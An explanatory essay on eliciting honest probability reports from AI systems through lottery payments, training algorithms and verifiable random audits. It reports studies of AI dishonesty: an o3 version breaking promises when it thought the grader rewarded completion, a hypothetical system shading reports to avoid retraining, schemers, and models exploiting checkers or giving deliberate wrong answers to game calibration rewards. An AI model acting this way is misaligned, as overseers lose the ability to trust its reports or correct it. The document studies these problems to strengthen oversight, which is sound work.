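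A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. Both versions are old and never had safety training, so the rates do not describe current products.

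Højmark and colleagues distinguish systems that value approval for its own sake from systems that seek it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The second kind of system's attitude to risk could affect its reports. Suppose such a system cares only about avoiding retraining, which it expects if any score falls below 0.5, and believes that an event has probability 0.8. An honest report will score only 0.36 if the event doesn't happen, while a report of 0.7 never scores below 0.51, so the system will prefer to report 0.7. If the developer instead used the score as the probability of awarding 1 rather than 0, the honest report would give the system its best chance of avoiding a low score.

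This example is hypothetical. The experiments measured whose wishes a system follows, which doesn't show how it values different amounts of reward. Training also discourages this kind of hedging, because the honest report still has the higher average score.

### Why correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove that training a system based only on its behavior cannot guarantee that it is honest, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty while an engineer checks its labels. The engineer judges all the training code correctly but would miss some subtler flaws in other code.

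The system could aim to give the label it believes is right or the label the engineer would give. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training code, so both earn full reward. If the training procedure might produce any system that performs perfectly, it might produce a system with either goal. If later code contains a flaw that the engineer would miss, a system that aims to give the engineer's label will call the code correct even if it has noticed the flaw.

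If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, a system that predicts and repeats those mistakes earns more reward than an honest one. Under the paper's assumptions, every system that performs as well as possible is therefore dishonest.

The theorem still applies when rewards are random. Friedl and colleagues define the best behavior as the one with the highest expected utility, and replacing a reward with a lottery that has the same average leaves every expected value unchanged. More generally, the two systems give identical answers throughout training, so any reward that depends only on the answers, the feedback and a chance draw is the same for both systems, whatever the draw.

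Randomness could still help the developer choose what to check. Suppose experts examine a random 1% of the code that the system labels in actual use, and the developer continues training on their verdicts. Some of that code will contain flaws that the engineer would miss, so the two goals will no longer earn the same reward. This works because the experts can find those flaws, and random sampling means they only have to check a small share of the code. The original problem remains for any flaw that the experts would also miss.

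The theorem shows that training might produce a dishonest system, but not how likely this is. A real training procedure may favor one goal over the other for a reason unrelated to reward, perhaps that one is easier to learn. Developers can look for evidence outside ordinary behavior by examining a system's internal workings or, as Højmark and colleagues did, by changing its beliefs about the grader.

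### What a lottery offer requires

Now suppose that a system already has preferences, and the overseer offers it a chance of winning a prize, with the chance set by the quadratic score. Honesty is the system's best policy if all of these conditions hold:

- The system prefers getting the prize to not getting it.
- The prize is worth the same to the system whether or not the event happens, and the system doesn't care how the overseer uses the report.
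- The system prefers a higher overall chance of winning to a lower one.
- The system believes that the overseer will run the lottery as described and hand over the prize.
- The overseer eventually learns whether the event happened.

Some evidence suggests that language models have preferences an overseer could use. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and to prefer tasks that resembled what they write when left to write freely. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. An overseer might therefore offer a period of free writing as a prize. But the models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if the answer would be helpful, so a prize for telling an unwelcome truth would have to outweigh that preference.

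A prize that seems attractive to people may not appeal to a model. In one scenario from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a model could choose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even gamble between 80 and 10, which averages 45. Claude Opus 5 chose the certain 14 and said that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If that explanation is accurate, offering it a chance of more autonomy would give it no reason to be honest. But models' explanations of their own choices are often unreliable.

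### When the event changes the value of the prize

A system can care about an event and still report its probability honestly under a lottery payment. Suppose an overseer asks a system how likely its developers are to retire it within a year. The system might want very much to stay in service, but an honest report is still its best choice if the report doesn't affect the decision and the prize is worth the same to it whether or not it is retired.

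The system will misreport if retirement changes what the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is computing time for a project, which is worth 4 to the system if it stays in service and only 1 if it is retired. If the system believes that retirement has probability 0.8, its expected gain from a report r is

0.8 × 1 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × 4 × [1 − r²].

The weights on the two outcomes, 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, are equal, so the system acts as if retirement had a probability of 0.5 and reports that number. In general, its reported odds equal the odds it believes, multiplied by the prize's value if the event happens and divided by the prize's value if it doesn't.

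A different system that believes 0.5 and values the prize equally in both cases would make exactly the same choices. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that, in general, choices among bets on an event cannot separate a reporter's belief from the event's effect on how much the reporter values the winnings. Neither fixed nor randomized payments can solve this problem without further information or assumptions.

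Tsakas shows that one more question can reveal whether the report was too high or too low. The overseer needs an action that would make the event somewhat more likely. In Tsakas's example, where the event is a candidate's victory, it is a donation to the candidate's campaign. In the retirement example, it could be a letter recommending retirement. After reporting, the system chooses between two coin tosses:

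- Heads brings both the prize and the letter, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the letter.

Each option gives a one-half chance of the prize and a one-half chance of the letter, so the choice depends only on whether the system wants them together. Suppose the prize is worth 1 with retirement and 4 without it, and the letter would raise the chance of retirement from 0.8 to 0.9. The prize's average value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 with the letter and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 without it. The system therefore prefers to keep them apart, which shows that its report was too low. A system that prefers them together has reported too high a number, and an honest one is indifferent. The test doesn't show the size of the error, and it doesn't detect lies meant to influence the overseer's decision, which can occur even if the prize is worth the same with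 or without retirement.

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, designed another partial remedy, an insurance game that participants play before they receive any relevant information. If they play an equilibrium, they will afterward treat lottery tickets as if the tickets' value did not depend on the event, and as if all participants had started from the same known probability. The overseer can then use a proper score paid in lottery tickets to find out how each participant's information changes that probability.

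It helps to begin before the information arrives because the overseer can then see how much the report changes. Suppose the system in the example first thought that retirement had even odds. It would have reported odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2. New evidence then raises its belief to 0.8 and its report to 0.5. The value of the prize distorts both reports by the same factor, so the reported odds and the believed odds both become four times as high. An overseer that starts from even odds can multiply them by four and recover the system's belief of 0.8.

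This way, the overseer learns the information behind the reporter's belief. If the reporter started from a different probability, the result will not match what it believes. The game also has to take place before the reporter learns anything relevant, which is difficult if an AI system acquired its knowledge in training. It also doesn't stop a system from lying to influence what the overseer does.

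### Are language models risk-averse?

An overseer who knew how a model valued different amounts of a prize could tailor a fixed payment and would not need a lottery. Findings on language models' attitudes to risk conflict. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two older OpenAI models imitate survey respondents choosing between lotteries. The models were generally more risk-averse than the real respondents and chose differently in English and Chinese.

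Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their rankings were consistent, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers reordered the options or added a third that was clearly worse.

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities found that newer models were closer to risk-neutral. In one test, models chose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which was effectively neutral because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token. Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer with a single token of text, so they could not write out calculations. This may explain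 part of the difference between the two studies, since the early models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study were also more risk-averse when they had to answer without explaining their reasoning.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate expected values and choose the higher one. If so, their risk neutrality comes from a method they apply to simple gambles, and may not extend to other choices. They were less neutral when the stakes were higher. For gambles worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the risk, and GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing. For gambles worth $10 million, Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%.

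Someone who values money at its logarithm would give up 13% in these gambles, slightly less than Opus 5 did at the highest stakes. If that person believed an event had probability 0.8 and were paid the quadratic score in money, with nothing added, they would report about 0.70. Risk attitudes this strong can therefore distort reports under a fixed payment.

A model's attitude to risk also depends on the kind of prize and who receives it. Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens would determine an amount of money, the amount of extra computing power, or how strongly future responses would be steered toward helpful behavior, 18 of the 20 reliable changes were toward caution. An overseer that measured a model's attitude with one kind of prize could therefore set the wrong payment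 when offering another. Comparisons between models may be more stable. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), the order of models from bold to cautious was the same across three tasks, except for one model.

A lottery payment avoids the need to measure any of this, but the system still has to respond to small differences in its chance of winning. A 10-point lie lowers that chance by only one percentage point, so lying and reporting honestly are almost equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster found that models' choices were least dependable in such cases. A model that calculates its chance of winning with each report should notice the difference. Some models may decline to participate, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did in the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues.

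### Would the system believe the offer?

Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that people may struggle to make credible promises to AI systems because they control so much of what the systems see and remember. In the o3 experiments, for example, Højmark and colleagues gave the system false beliefs about what its grader rewards, and the system acted on them. A system that knows about such methods has reason to doubt any offer it receives.

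Finnveden has proposed that AI companies publish policies on when they will be honest with their systems, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out such a policy. If a company adopts it early, public discussion of the policy could enter the training data of later systems, although a company could fake that data too. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, so that less depends on long-term promises. Lotteries are harder for the system to verify than sure payments, because a system that receives nothing may just have been unlucky, rather than cheated by the overseer.

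The overseer also needs to find out the truth, which is easy if the question is whether a program will pass a test tomorrow but much harder if it is whether the system is hiding its goals. Rewarding confessions without checking them creates an incentive to lie. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) considers a developer who rewards a system for admitting that it can't solve a task. If this reward is larger than the payoff from honest work, the system can gain by calling solvable tasks unsolvable. The developer then has to check a sample of these reports, and a larger one when honest work takes more effort.

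### Offers made to AI systems

Most proposals for paying AI systems concern schemers, meaning systems that secretly work against their developers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. According to a summary of the paper, a system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, while a weaker one might have no better option than to accept. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has tested whether a version of Claude would accept such a deal. *Making deals with AIs* describes a tournament with current models and suggests a foundation that would later reward systems that had cooperated.

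Published offers to AI systems do not appear to have used lottery payments. They reward a system for disclosing something or cooperating, and a fixed prize is enough if the overseer can check that the system has done so. A lottery would be useful if the overseer wanted an exact probability, such as the chance that a program contains a hidden flaw.

Lotteries can also make a deal more expensive. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* argues that it would be very cheap to buy off a system whose utility levels off as its resources grow. Such a system is risk-averse, so it prefers a sure payment to a lottery with the same average payout. For example, if it values resources at their square root, 25 units for certain are worth 5 to it. A 25% chance of 100 units costs the overseer the same on average but is worth only 2.5 to the system. An overseer that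 needs the system to report a probability could pay a sure amount for participation and add a small lottery to reward accuracy.

### The case for necessity

The argument that randomness is necessary is strongest when an overseer wants an exact probability from a system with settled preferences, will observe the event once, and cannot rule out any attitude to risk. The proof by Schlag and van der Weele then applies, so no fixed payment can guarantee an honest report. A lottery payment can guarantee one if the system meets the conditions above.

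One objection is that a developer could train a system to be risk-neutral and then reward it with a fixed score. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model toward several levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. The objection is persuasive for a system that behaves the same way in training and afterward, but weaker for a schemer, which might match the target in training and return to its own preferences when it receives a real offer. The proof by Friedl and colleagues covers goals in general, so it allows for this possibility.

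A model may also have no settled utility function. If its choices change with the order in which options are listed, no single curve describes how it values the prize. We can then conclude little about the model from the theorem about fixed payments. The guarantee for lottery payments also fails, because the model may not consistently prefer a higher chance of winning.

If a system has something to hide, its attitude to risk may be a minor problem. It cares mainly about what the overseer will do after learning the truth, and a lottery doesn't change that. To get an honest report, the overseer would need to offer a prize that outweighs the system's interest in hiding the truth, or have a good chance of catching a lie.

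## What do random rewards cost in training?

The simplest training algorithms respond only to the average reward, so a lottery just adds noise. But some popular algorithms also respond to other features of the reward distribution, and under these a proper score can train a model to exaggerate, with or without a lottery.

### Why only the average matters

A language model gives each possible answer with some probability, and reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. In the basic method, policy gradient, the algorithm samples a report r, observes a reward R and changes the model's parameters by a small multiple of

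R × ∇ log π(r).

Here π(r) is the model's current probability of giving that report, and ∇ log π(r) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. A larger reward produces a larger step toward repeating the report. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) traces this rule to an algorithm Williams published in 1992 and shows that several popular methods for training language models are variations on it.

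Any single step depends on luck. Averaged over all possible reports and rewards, the step is

Σ π(r) × E[R | r] × ∇ log π(r) = ∇ Σ π(r) × E[R | r],

where E[R | r] is the average reward for report r. The right side is the direction in which the model's overall average reward rises fastest. Since each report's reward enters only through its average, two rewards with the same average lead to the same expected step.

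A lottery that pays 1 with probability equal to the score has an average payout equal to the score, so the overseer can skip the draw and use the score itself as the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) does something similar. It replaces a right-or-wrong verdict on one sampled answer with the model's probability of giving the reference answer, and proves that this never increases the noise in the training update.

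### How many outcomes the noise costs

Suppose a model reports 0.8 for events that happen 80% of the time. If the overseer uses the quadratic score itself as the reward, the model gets 0.96 in 80% of cases and 0.36 in the rest. The average is 0.84 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576. If the overseer instead uses the score as the chance of winning a reward of 1, the model wins 84% of the time and the variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344. Randomizing the reward therefore raises the standard deviation from 0.24 to about 0.37.

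Reporting 0.7 instead would lower the average reward by only 0.01, and the algorithm has to detect this difference through the noise. As a rough standard, the difference should be twice its standard error, the typical error in estimating it from a sample. If the algorithm tries each report on separate events, it needs about 3,300 events per report with amounts and 11,000 with the lottery.

The gap is much wider if the algorithm scores both reports against the same events. When the reward is given as an amount, a report of 0.8 earns 0.05 more than 0.7 if the event happens and 0.15 less if it doesn't, so 256 events are enough to compare them. With a separate lottery draw for each report, the same comparison takes about 7,900 events, 31 times as many. Using one draw for both reports reduces this to about 2,800. A real training run pools evidence from many similar questions, so these numbers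 are a better guide to how many times more data a lottery needs than to the total a developer would need.

An overseer can't always compute the average directly. For example, an AI judge may give only a yes-or-no verdict, which can vary each time it judges the same answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the variance of one such verdict as μ(1 − μ), where μ is the chance of a yes. Averaging ten independent verdicts of the same kind would cut the variance to a tenth.

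### When the algorithm divides by the spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected step. The division changes what the algorithm maximizes, as well as the scale of the rewards.

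Davis and Recht work this out for rewards of 0 or 1. If t is the model's probability of earning a reward of 1 on some question, the basic algorithm raises t, while GRPO raises approximately

h(t) = 2 arcsin √t.

The result is exact in an idealized case with very large groups. When a question has a correct answer, the change makes little difference to the goal, because both t and h(t) are highest when the model is always right. The change matters more for probability reports, because no single report is best both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

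Suppose the training data consist of questions with recorded outcomes, and the event happened in 80% of the questions that look alike to the model. The model has to give all of them the same report r. GRPO scores the whole group of sampled reports on each question against that question's one recorded outcome. With a lottery, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² where the event happened and 1 − r² where it didn't. GRPO applies h to each of these chances separately, so it maximizes

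0.8 × h(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × h(1 − r²).

At the maximum the slope is zero, which requires

0.8/√(1 − (1 − r)²) = 0.2/√(1 − r²).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives 15r² + 2r − 16 = 0, and the positive solution is r ≈ 0.968. The objective is 2.45 at the honest report of 0.8, 2.56 at 0.968 and 2.51 at 1, so the solution is a maximum. Even with the lottery, the model learns to report 97% when the true probability is 80%.

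This happens because the standard deviation of the reward depends on whether the event happens. At an honest report of 0.8, the model wins 96% of the lotteries when the event happens, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 36% when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Dividing by the standard deviation gives questions where the event happens a weight of 5.1 and the others a weight of 2.1. The algorithm then adjusts the report as if the event had a probability of 0.91. The imbalance grows as the report rises, and the report stops rising only at 0.97.

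A lottery would work under GRPO if each sampled report were scored using a new run of the event as well as a new lottery draw. The group would then have a single overall chance of winning, 0.84 − (r − 0.8)², and any increasing function of that chance is highest when r = 0.8. An overseer can do this with a simulated event, which it can rerun, but not with a one-time event such as last year's election.

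Other algorithms distort reports in the opposite direction. In rejection sampling, the developer trains the model to imitate only the answers that earned a reward. Davis and Recht show that this corresponds to a function close to log t. With the same lottery and a true probability of 0.8, the best report under a logarithm is about 0.70. The training algorithm can therefore produce an effect like a risk preference even if the model has no such preference, and a lottery over recorded outcomes does not remove that effect.

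### Overconfidence in practice

If the overseer gives the score directly as the reward, GRPO does even worse. When the sampled reports for a question are close together, their rewards differ by roughly the slope of the score times the differences between the reports. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the slope. Each question then pushes the report up if the event happened and down if it didn't, by the same amount however extreme the report already is. If the event happened on 80% of questions, the report will rise until it reaches the top of the scale.

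Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a yes. They rewarded it with the logarithmic score and limited its reports to between 0.01 and 0.99. Under GRPO, the model ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation.

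They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 when the training algorithm divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.04 when it didn't. Accuracy was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't use this division, also produced well-calibrated models.

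Dropping the division by the standard deviation works because the remaining update is, on average, exactly (G − 1)/G times the correct one, where G is the number of answers in the group. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, proves more generally that subtracting the group average preserves the target of a proper score. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the target unless the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) dropped the division because it shrinks the rare, large penalties that teach a forecaster to be cautious. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also leaves it out, to keep each scoring rule on its original scale. Without the division, honest reporting is again optimal under a lottery, but it is also optimal under the plain score, which adds less noise.

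### Training on fixed scores

Developers have trained models to state calibrated confidence using fixed scores, without a lottery. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, rewarding its stated confidence with a logarithmic score. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The error also fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions outside the training data, but it did not improve on a test of common sense.

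In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the other model. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46, so much of the overconfidence remained.

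These studies compare confidence with correctness, not with what the model believes. The models are also small and date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results are good evidence that a fixed score can train a model to report useful probabilities.

A score for confidence can create a different problem if the model also chooses the answer. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated. This resembles the adviser who steers the overseer toward a predictable action. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus k times the squared error. A model that has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly expects

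p − k × p(1 − p).

With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never below the zero that a deliberate mistake earns. With k = 2, it is negative for any p below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right would expect −0.08 from an honest attempt, so it would score higher by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B. On one dataset, changing k from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy from 20% to 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. Training on the squared error alone, with no reward for correct answers, reduced accuracy to almost zero. Randomizing the reward would not have helped, because the deliberate mistake has the higher average reward.

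### Noise the overseer did not choose

Most of the noise in training rewards comes from checkers that make mistakes. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct programs earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, a difference of 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference J, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It proves, in a simplified model of GRPO, that whenever J is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is zero the model learns nothing, and if it is negative the model learns to give wrong answers. The paper's experiments with Python programming showed the same boundary at zero.

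Training runs are finite, so noise can still lower the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model trained by Rad and colleagues scored 20.8 with a clean checker. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when they were mostly accepting wrong ones. Noise did less damage in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where raising both error rates from 5% to 30% reduced the best average test reward from 0.892 to 0.869, although the experiment used a single random seed.

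*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse model, which seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference partly to a penalty that many developers add for moving far from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the trained model ends up closer to the original.

If the overseer knows the error rates, it can correct for them by subtracting the false acceptance rate from each reward and dividing the result by J. With the checker above, an accepted program earns 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33, which averages 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. But the correction raises the reward's standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.67. A lottery payment needs no correction, because its average already equals the score.

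Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful than random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When this kind of false acceptance occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it because the extra reward was too small. Wrong answer keys are also harmful, because they repeat the same mistake whenever the question comes up, so more samples don't average it out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from checker errors, which it describes as often fixable. Gupta and Joshi report that using the model's own mistakes as answer keys lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

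### Labelling a random share of episodes

Randomness is more useful for deciding which episodes to check. An episode is one attempt at a task, and checking whether it succeeded may take far more work than producing it, for instance if a specialist has to read a long proof. An overseer that can label only 10% of episodes can choose them at random and train only on those. The labelled episodes are then a smaller sample, and each label is as informative as if the overseer had labelled everything.

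Random labelling can lose a lot of information if the rewards are scaled carelessly. Suppose the overseer gives every unlabelled episode a reward of zero and multiplies the labelled rewards by ten to compensate. The average reward is still right, but most of the variation now comes from which episodes were labelled. For the model that honestly reports 0.8, each label becomes about 12 times less informative. Subtracting the average reward before multiplying avoids this loss.

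Random expert labels are especially useful alongside a quick checker that a model might learn to fool. The overseer can use the checker's score as the reward for every episode and send a random tenth of episodes to an expert. For those, the overseer adds ten times the expert's score minus the checker's. An answer that fools the checker then earns 1 nine times out of ten and 1 − 10 = −9 otherwise, which averages to zero. The model therefore gains nothing on average by fooling the checker, as long as it can't influence which episodes the expert sees.

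Random rewards add variance. If half of all answers are correct and the two verdicts differ in 10% of cases, the variance of the reward is 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.15, compared with 0.25 if the expert labelled everything. Using only the expert's labels, after subtracting their average and multiplying the result by ten, would give 2.5. The extra variance is worth accepting if expert labels are expensive and the model can exploit the cheap checker's mistakes. If those mistakes are rare and random, the cheap verdict alone may train a better model for the same money. The protection also takes time to work, since a new trick has a 35% chance of escaping the expert in all of its first ten uses.

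Random selection is inefficient when the problem is rare. If a model lies in one episode out of 1,000, 1,000 random labels have only a 63% chance of including at least one lie. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead use true labels for the problems where they seem most useful, and train on labels inferred from the model's own answers for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the method selected the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. Correcting a random fifth of the labels leaves most of the wrong ones in place.

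As with audits, a model can learn to avoid labels if the overseer chooses which reports to label based on what the model says, so the overseer should select some of them at random. The risk is greatest if the model decides when to be checked. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward and decides when observing is worthwhile. This suits a learner that benefits from accurate feedback, but it would let a dishonest model avoid the checks most likely to expose it.

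## How can anyone verify that the draw was fair?

If an overseer promises to pay the quadratic score in dollars, the reporter can calculate what it is owed once it sees the outcome. As the computer scientist Ed Felten points out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), anyone who knows a fixed rule and its inputs can check a result by running the rule again. A lottery is harder to check, because one loss is consistent with any stated chance of winning below 100%.

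### Testing a promised rate

Many draws together provide evidence about the odds. Suppose an overseer promises to audit each report with 10% probability but secretly uses 5%. An outside evaluator who looks at 180 reports can expect 18 audits at the promised rate and 9 at the secret one. If the evaluator objects whenever it finds 11 or fewer, it will wrongly accuse an honest overseer about 5% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 81% of the time. Distinguishing a secret rate of 0.5% from a promised 1% with similar reliability takes about 2,000 reports. A reporter who files one report a week and sees only its own results would need three and a half years to collect 180.

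The overseer can make its audit rate easier to check by promising a number instead of a probability. If it promises to audit exactly 10 of every 100 reports, anyone with access to the records can count the audits. It has to collect all 100 reports before choosing which to audit, because otherwise the remaining reporters would know, after the tenth audit, that they were safe.

Counting audits doesn't show that the overseer chose them at random. The overseer could audit exactly ten reports but pick the ten easiest to check, or spare a reporter it favors. It could also rerun the draw thousands of times on a computer and keep the result it likes best.

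### Why would an overseer skip its own audits?

Even an overseer with no favorites has a reason to break its promise to audit, because auditing honest reports uses resources and finds nothing wrong. A reporter who expects the overseer to skip audits has less reason to be honest.

Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, notes that many contracts let an employer check on a worker without stating how often, and that a court could hardly verify a promised frequency. The employer and worker then play an inspection game, so some shirking remains. In the earlier version of that game, a harsher penalty did not reduce lying. Here a higher wage does reduce shirking, because the employer keeps the wage if it catches the worker shirking and so gains more from checking. However, no finite wage eliminates shirking.

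Strausz also finds that an employer can be worse off if it decides whether to check after seeing the worker's results, because good results weaken its motive to check. An overseer that reads a plausible report before deciding whether to audit it is similarly tempted to skip the audit.

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies repeated inspections of a firm that reports its own violations. The inspector has a reason to keep to a schedule, because the firm notices a skipped visit and stops making an effort. Random inspections would be cheaper if the inspector could commit to them, but without commitment they offer no advantage, because the firm can't tell when one has been skipped. Scheduled visits work only if compliance tends to last. If compliance can change quickly, the inspector has to visit so often that its costs grow without limit. This is discouraging for AI oversight,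 because a system can lie in one answer and be honest in the next.

One remedy is to have one party decide whether to inspect and another bear the cost. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. Outsourcing the whole job would only pass the temptation to skip costly inspections on to the contractor. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can match the results of full commitment by giving a manager authority over tax audits, with simple incentives based on publicly observable totals.

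In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), a supplier tells a mediator in confidence whether its costs are low or high. Low-cost suppliers have a reason to claim high costs. The mediator draws a contract at random and tells the buyer whether to audit. The buyer sees the contract but not the report. One contract comes with an audit, and the mediator gives it to some suppliers of both kinds. The audit leads to a penalty for those with low costs. If an audit costs 5 and the penalty is 50, auditing pays for itself as long as at least 10% of the suppliers with that contract have low costs. The buyer therefore wants to audit even though every supplier told the mediator the truth. Like planted errors, this gives the checker something to find, but everyone has to trust the mediator's draw.

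### Breaking the rules without detection

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study when an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately will follow the announced rules. The auctioneer can deviate in any way that leaves each bidder with an "innocent explanation". For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can charge $99 to a winner who bid $100, because another bidder might have offered $99. A rule is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following it as by any such deviation. An auction where winners pay their own bids is credible in their model, since each winner knows what the price should be. However, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that even the best auction of this kind stops being credible if the seller has private information about its own costs.

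Randomizing doesn't improve the auctioneer's incentives. Akbarpour and Li explain that if a randomized rule is credible, it remains credible when the auctioneer sets the outcome of the draw beforehand, because this leaves fewer innocent explanations for breaking the rule. In an audit, "your report was not drawn" is an innocent explanation for every check the overseer skips. Cryptography can remove this excuse by producing a draw that the overseer cannot choose and others can later reconstruct.

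### Sealing a seed in advance

In a second post, *Accountable Algorithms: An Example* (2012), Felten describes an airport security agency that searches a random 5% of travelers:

1. In the morning, the agency chooses a secret number R, called a seed, and publishes a sealed version of it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The sum of R and Q is the day's key.
3. When a traveler arrives, a public formula turns the key and the traveler's name into a yes or a no. It gives a yes for about 5% of names, in a pattern that nobody can predict without the key.
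4. In the evening, the agency reveals R. Travelers can add Q, run the formula on their own names and compare the results with what happened at the checkpoint.

The seal can be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from R. Nobody can feasibly recover a long random number from its fingerprint or find a second number that matches it.

Without the dice, the agency could try many seeds before sealing one. An overseer who wanted to spare 100 particular reports from a 10% audit would need about 38,000 tries on average, which a computer could make in seconds. With the dice, one traveler can prove that the agency broke the rule, and anyone can confirm the accusation. But the method detects cheating only afterward. In replies to readers, Felten adds that the "name" has to be unique and outside the traveler's control. Otherwise, someone could find a name that the agency doesn't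 search and use it again.

### Combining seeds from both sides

The overseer and the reporter can also produce the draw together by combining a random number from each, as the debaters do in doubly efficient debate. Each side commits to its number before either reveals one.

The weakness is that one side has to reveal its number first. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes a participant who sees the other number, dislikes the result and claims that a system failure destroyed their own. A reporter that can force one new draw this way can reduce a 10% chance of an audit to 1%.

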